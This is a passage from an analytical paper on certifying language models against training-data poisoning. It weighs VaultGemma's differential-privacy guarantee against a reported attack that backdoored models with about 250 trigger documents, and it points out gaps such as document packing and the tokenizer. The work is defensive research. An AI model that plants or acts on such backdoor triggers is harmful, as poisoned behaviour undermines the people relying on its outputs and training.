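almost the same as for one photograph in the CIFAR-10 setting. A yes-or-no property that holds in 90% of training runs could then withstand about 27 poisoned sequences, or around ten documents. This is a rough estimate, and a defender could not turn it into a certificate without knowing how often the property holds across training runs. Google used 2,048 chips to train the model once, so training it a thousand times to find out is not realistic.

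More data would improve this comparison. The radius grows with the dataset if the other settings stay the same, while Souly and colleagues' attack needed about the same number of documents at every size they tried. A radius of 500 to 750 sequences would require roughly 18 to 27 times as much text as Google used.

Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, so it is unclear whether 250 documents would backdoor a privately trained model like VaultGemma. Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million training samples and detected no memorized text. However, 250 documents with the same trigger teach a shared pattern, and private training is supposed to preserve patterns that many examples share. Private training also made the model weaker. VaultGemma scored 39.1% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, compared with 61.0% for the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same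 size.

The guarantee is also limited because its unit of privacy is a sequence, which Google makes by packing documents together, while an attacker publishes web pages. Depending on how the packing works, one extra document could shift the boundaries of many later sequences, changing all of them. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was not trained privately, so the guarantee does not cover changes to its training text.

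### A certificate for generated text

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so a certificate for text would have to cover a property of the answer that a fixed rule can check. Souly and colleagues measured whether the text became gibberish, whether it switched from English to German, and whether the model complied with a harmful request. They used another language model to judge compliance. A certificate that relied on such a judge would be subject to its mistakes, and the judge's training data would have to be trustworthy.

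The privacy bound carries over to any such property. Generating an answer is a computation on the trained model, so the same bound applies to a 500-word answer as to its first word. The certificate should limit the probability of a harmful answer rather than use a majority vote, which a model would pass even if it revealed passwords in 40% of its answers. For example, the certificate might guarantee that a model newly trained on data with at most five poisoned documents has at most a 1% chance of answering a given request with code that contains a certain flaw.

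The trigger is the hardest part to define. A limit on the number of added words is a poor counterpart to ρ because "reply in German" is also a short addition, and the model should obey it. A joint certificate that ruled out any change in the answer after a few extra words would also rule out following such instructions. A training-only certificate avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt, trigger included, with and without the poisoned documents. The defender would need to compute it for each prompt as it arrived, and to count changes to the training data in units that an attacker controls, such as documents, websites or user accounts.
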